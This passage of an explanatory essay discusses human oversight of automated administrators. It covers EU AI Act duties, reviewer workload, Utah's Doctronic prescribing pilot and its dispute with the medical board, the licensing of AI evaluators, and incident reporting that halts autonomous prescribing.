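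The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes account of people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. Article 14 requires high-risk systems, which include many used to make decisions about public benefits, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, and they must stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. When a system identifies someone by biometric data such as a face, two competent people generally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

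These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as public benefits. A legal duty to be aware of a bias will not remove it. Reviewers also need enough time. Suppose an automated administrator makes 100,000 decisions a month and a reviewer can properly examine 20 an hour. Checking a tenth of the decisions would take 500 hours a month, which is full-time work for about three people. An employer who assigns only one person is in effect choosing to make most of the reviews a formality.

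### Boards, evaluators and patients

Outsiders can catch problems that a tired reviewer misses, if someone listens to them. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it went live. The board argued that each prescription renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement, because patients may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately.

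The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot on the grounds that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch and a physician was still approving every renewal. It reminded the board, 11 of whose 14 members had signed the letter, that its role was advisory. It also objected that such letters should result from public meetings.

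The board was in the position of a Chinese censor, free to object but dependent on someone else to act. It did gain some influence through a working group that now meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals. The state also tightened the Doctronic agreement and removed two drugs from the list. At first the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so a rarely used drug might have escaped close review if common drugs made up most of the 250. Now each group of drugs needs 250 prescriptions of its own.

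The legislature told the state office both to protect the public and to foster innovation, and these goals can conflict. The office cannot approve a pilot alone, because the agency that regulates the profession must also sign. It also publishes its agreements and submits a report to the legislature every year. The chain of oversight therefore ends, at least formally, with politicians whom voters can remove, as in one of Hurwicz's solutions.

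Utah will add outside evaluators for future proposals, and the office itself will approve them. In 2026 people in Washington were divided over a similar question, who should examine the most advanced AI models. In October The Next Web reported on a draft law that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would have needed no licence under the draft, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require outside testing and place evaluators inside the companies.

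A licence would let a government remove an evaluator who goes easy on clients. It would also give the licensing body power over evaluators whose findings it dislikes. If companies choose and pay their evaluators, they can still favour lenient ones, licensed or not. Either bill could adopt Gujarat's remedy of assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central fund.

Patients and pharmacists also provide information from outside the chain. In the Doctronic pilot, a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to a physician at the company. In Nolla's, patients can reach a doctor free at any hour, and a reported injury or a disagreement between doctor and system triggers an immediate review. Complaining is much safer than it was under a Spanish magistrate. But the harm can be harder to recognize than a farmer's loss of his field, because a patient whose skin fails to improve may not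 know that another cream would have worked better.

### Where the comparison with inspectors breaks down

An automated administrator is easier to test than a magistrate. Its overseers can give it the same case a thousand times, change one detail and see whether the decision changes, whereas an emperor could not rerun a governor's year in office with a different harvest to see whether he would steal. The overseers can also run it on invented patients before using it on real ones.

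An empire had well over a thousand magistrates with different faults, so a bad one ruined one county. Thousands of patients may deal with copies of a single system, and all of them will be exposed to any fault it has. A faulty update can reach every user within minutes. But auditors can also learn about every copy by examining one, provided the copies run the same version with the same instructions, and one correction can repair them all.

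The order of checks matters more when the administrator works quickly. A censor's memorial might arrive months after the offence, but the magistrate could hear only so many cases in the meantime. Software can make tens of thousands of decisions before the first monthly report is due. Utah's rules therefore require companies running these newer pilots to report a severe injury, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours. The report immediately halts autonomous prescribing, and physicians go back to approving every prescription until the state is satisfied.
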